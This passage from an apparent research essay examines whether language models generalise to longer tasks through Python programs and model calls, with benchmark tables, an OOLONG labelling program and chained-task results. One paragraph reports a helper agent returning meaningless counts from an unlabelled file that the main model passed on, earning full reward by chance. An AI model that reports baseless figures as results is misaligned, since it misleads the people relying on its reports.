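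The table compares three set-ups, each before and after training on a mixture of the short tasks. Scores run from 0 to 1 and are for the longer versions of those tasks.

| Test | Length compared with training | Whole text in the prompt | Python only | Python and model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRCRv2 (finding passages) | 64× | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.00 → 0.56 | 0.02 → 0.88 |
| GraphWalks (following links) | 2–8× | 0.08 → 0.08 | 0.14 → 0.84 | 0.30 → 0.98 |
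| Ada-LEval (choosing an answer) | 16× | 0.28 → 0.36 | 0.16 → 0.32 | 0.24 → 0.46 |
| LongBench-Pro (mixed tasks) | 8× | 0.30 → 0.37 | 0.11 → 0.28 | 0.26 → 0.40 |
| OOLONG (counting types) | 8× | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.14 → 0.00 | 0.32 → 0.60 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 4× | 0.24 → 0.28 | 0.10 → 0.34 | 0.18 → 0.75 |

After training, Python with model calls had the highest score on every test. The comparison on MRCRv2 is lopsided, because its texts run to two to four million tokens and the model was built to read only 262,144. On GraphWalks, a few lines of Python can solve the problem by searching the text for a name, so success requires little understanding of language. OOLONG is more informative, because a program cannot sort the questions without calling a model.

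### Where the composition happens

Zhang and colleagues explain these gains with the idea of a *locally in-distribution* task. The task as a whole is new to the model, but each call receives a familiar kind of input that the model can handle, even if that exact input did not occur in training.

One pair of runs on OOLONG shows how this works. During training, the model had a list of 787 general-knowledge questions and had to say whether more of them had a place or a person as the answer. It wrote a program that did roughly this:

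```python
labels = []
for batch in split(questions, 20):
    labels += ask_model("Label the type of each answer:", batch)

compare(labels.count("location"), labels.count("human being"))
```

In the test, the list had 6,374 questions, and the model had to compare people with things. It wrote essentially the same program as in the first run. The first run needed 40 batches and the second 319, plus a trial call or two in each. No call received more than 20 questions, so the longer task only required the labelling model to handle more calls of the same kind.

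In OOLONG, the loop supplies the productivity. SCAN's length split requires the network itself to apply its rules for longer than it did in training. In OOLONG, the Python interpreter does the repeating, and a `for` loop is as reliable on its 319th pass as on its first. Python also does the counting and comparing. The network contributes the labels and a program it had already learned to write.

On the longer OOLONG lists, the calls labelled 81.7% of questions correctly before training and 83.7% afterwards, while the score for whole tasks rose far more. This is further evidence that training taught the main model a strategy for dividing up the work but barely changed how well it understood a question.

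In this arrangement a symbolic system does the combining and is systematic by design, so it would not have changed Fodor and Pylyshyn's view of networks. The network still has to turn an English instruction into a suitable program, which may itself take some compositional ability. But in these runs the program hardly changed between training and test, so they provide little evidence about that ability.

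The programming language may not be essential either. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler system. The model writes special markers to open a fresh context for each sub-problem. One of their examples is `add(square(double(2)), 1)`, keeping only the last digit at each step. Doubling gives 4, squaring gives 6 and adding one gives 7. An ordinary chain of thought puts all these steps into one growing text, which the model can read in full. In the recursive version, the model sees only the current sub-problem and the answers to any smaller ones.

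Both versions learned from the same runs. The ordinary version caught up on problems like those in training once it had enough data, but its accuracy collapsed on somewhat longer ones, while the recursive version stayed accurate. Yang and colleagues prove that an ordinary transformer can imitate the recursive one with a fixed number of extra layers and a constant-factor increase in parameters, so lack of capacity does not explain the failure. But the ordinary transformer can also learn shortcuts, such as copying an earlier value that always equalled the answer in training. Hiding the rest of the text removes the shortcut. Isolating the sub-problems can therefore improve generalisation even when the model writes no Python.

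### When the same program is not enough

Zhang and colleagues express the conditions for success as a bound. If the highest possible reward is 1, the average reward on new tasks is at least

$$1-\varepsilon_{\text{train}}-\varepsilon_{\text{program}}-\varepsilon_{\text{calls}}$$

The first error is how poorly the system performs on its training tasks. The second is how much the main model's programs change between the old tasks and the new ones, and the third is how much worse those programs work on the new material. The bound mostly restates the idea in symbols, but it shows that a familiar program doesn't guarantee good performance if its calls fail.

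One example of such a failure comes from a more conventional harness, in which the main model hands work to helpers. The main model asked a helper to count the questions of two types with a shell command, and the helper reported 12 and 1. The file contained no labels to count, so these numbers meant little, but the comparison happened to be right and earned full reward. On a list eight times as long, the model made the same two requests, received the same two numbers and gave the same answer, which was now wrong.

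Learned strategies also carried over poorly to messier work. Training a stronger model, Qwen3.8-27B, on the short tasks raised its average on eight harder benchmarks only from 46.1 to 48.5. A version called RLM-27B reached 58.5, but much of the decomposition came from outside the model, because it had learned from example programs for invented tasks that another AI model had designed with the benchmarks in mind.

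RLM-27B also provides a direct comparison between combining tasks inside one context and combining them through a program. The researchers picked 87 tasks that it solved 97.5% of the time and joined them at random into chains of four, where each correct answer unlocked the next task. If success on each task were independent of the others, the model should have finished about

$$0.975^4=90\%$$

of the chains. It finished 55.2%. (The estimate is probably a little high, because the researchers chose tasks on which this model had done well.) After further training to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of the system, it finished 77.5%. Merely suggesting this in the prompt lowered the figure to 47.2%. The model could do each part and still often failed at the sequence, and giving each part its own context recovered much of the loss.

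### What is left for the code hypothesis

None of these experiments compares a model trained on code with one that was not. In Tong's study, answers in prose and in Python did equally well, which counts against the idea that models reason better while writing code. But training on code may already have improved both kinds of answer equally, so the study doesn't show whether that training improves reasoning.

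Training on code helps a model write programs, and a model that writes good programs can use an interpreter to handle far longer tasks than it could manage alone. This is a strong practical reason to include code in pretraining, whether or not the code hypothesis is true. The model and interpreter together would generalise better even if nothing learned from code transferred to English.

Researchers could help test the hypothesis by applying Tong's three methods to models like Petty's, which differ only in the share of code in their training data, and using tasks with held-out combinations. If accuracy in prose rose with the share of code, training on code would have changed something in the network that works outside code. If only the accuracy of executed programs rose, the models would just have become better at writing programs.

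The distinction matters more as interpreters become a standard part of AI products. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, already let programs call tools and other models. A high score for compositional generalisation from such a product could come from its network, its interpreter or the way its software divides up the work, and the score alone does not show which.
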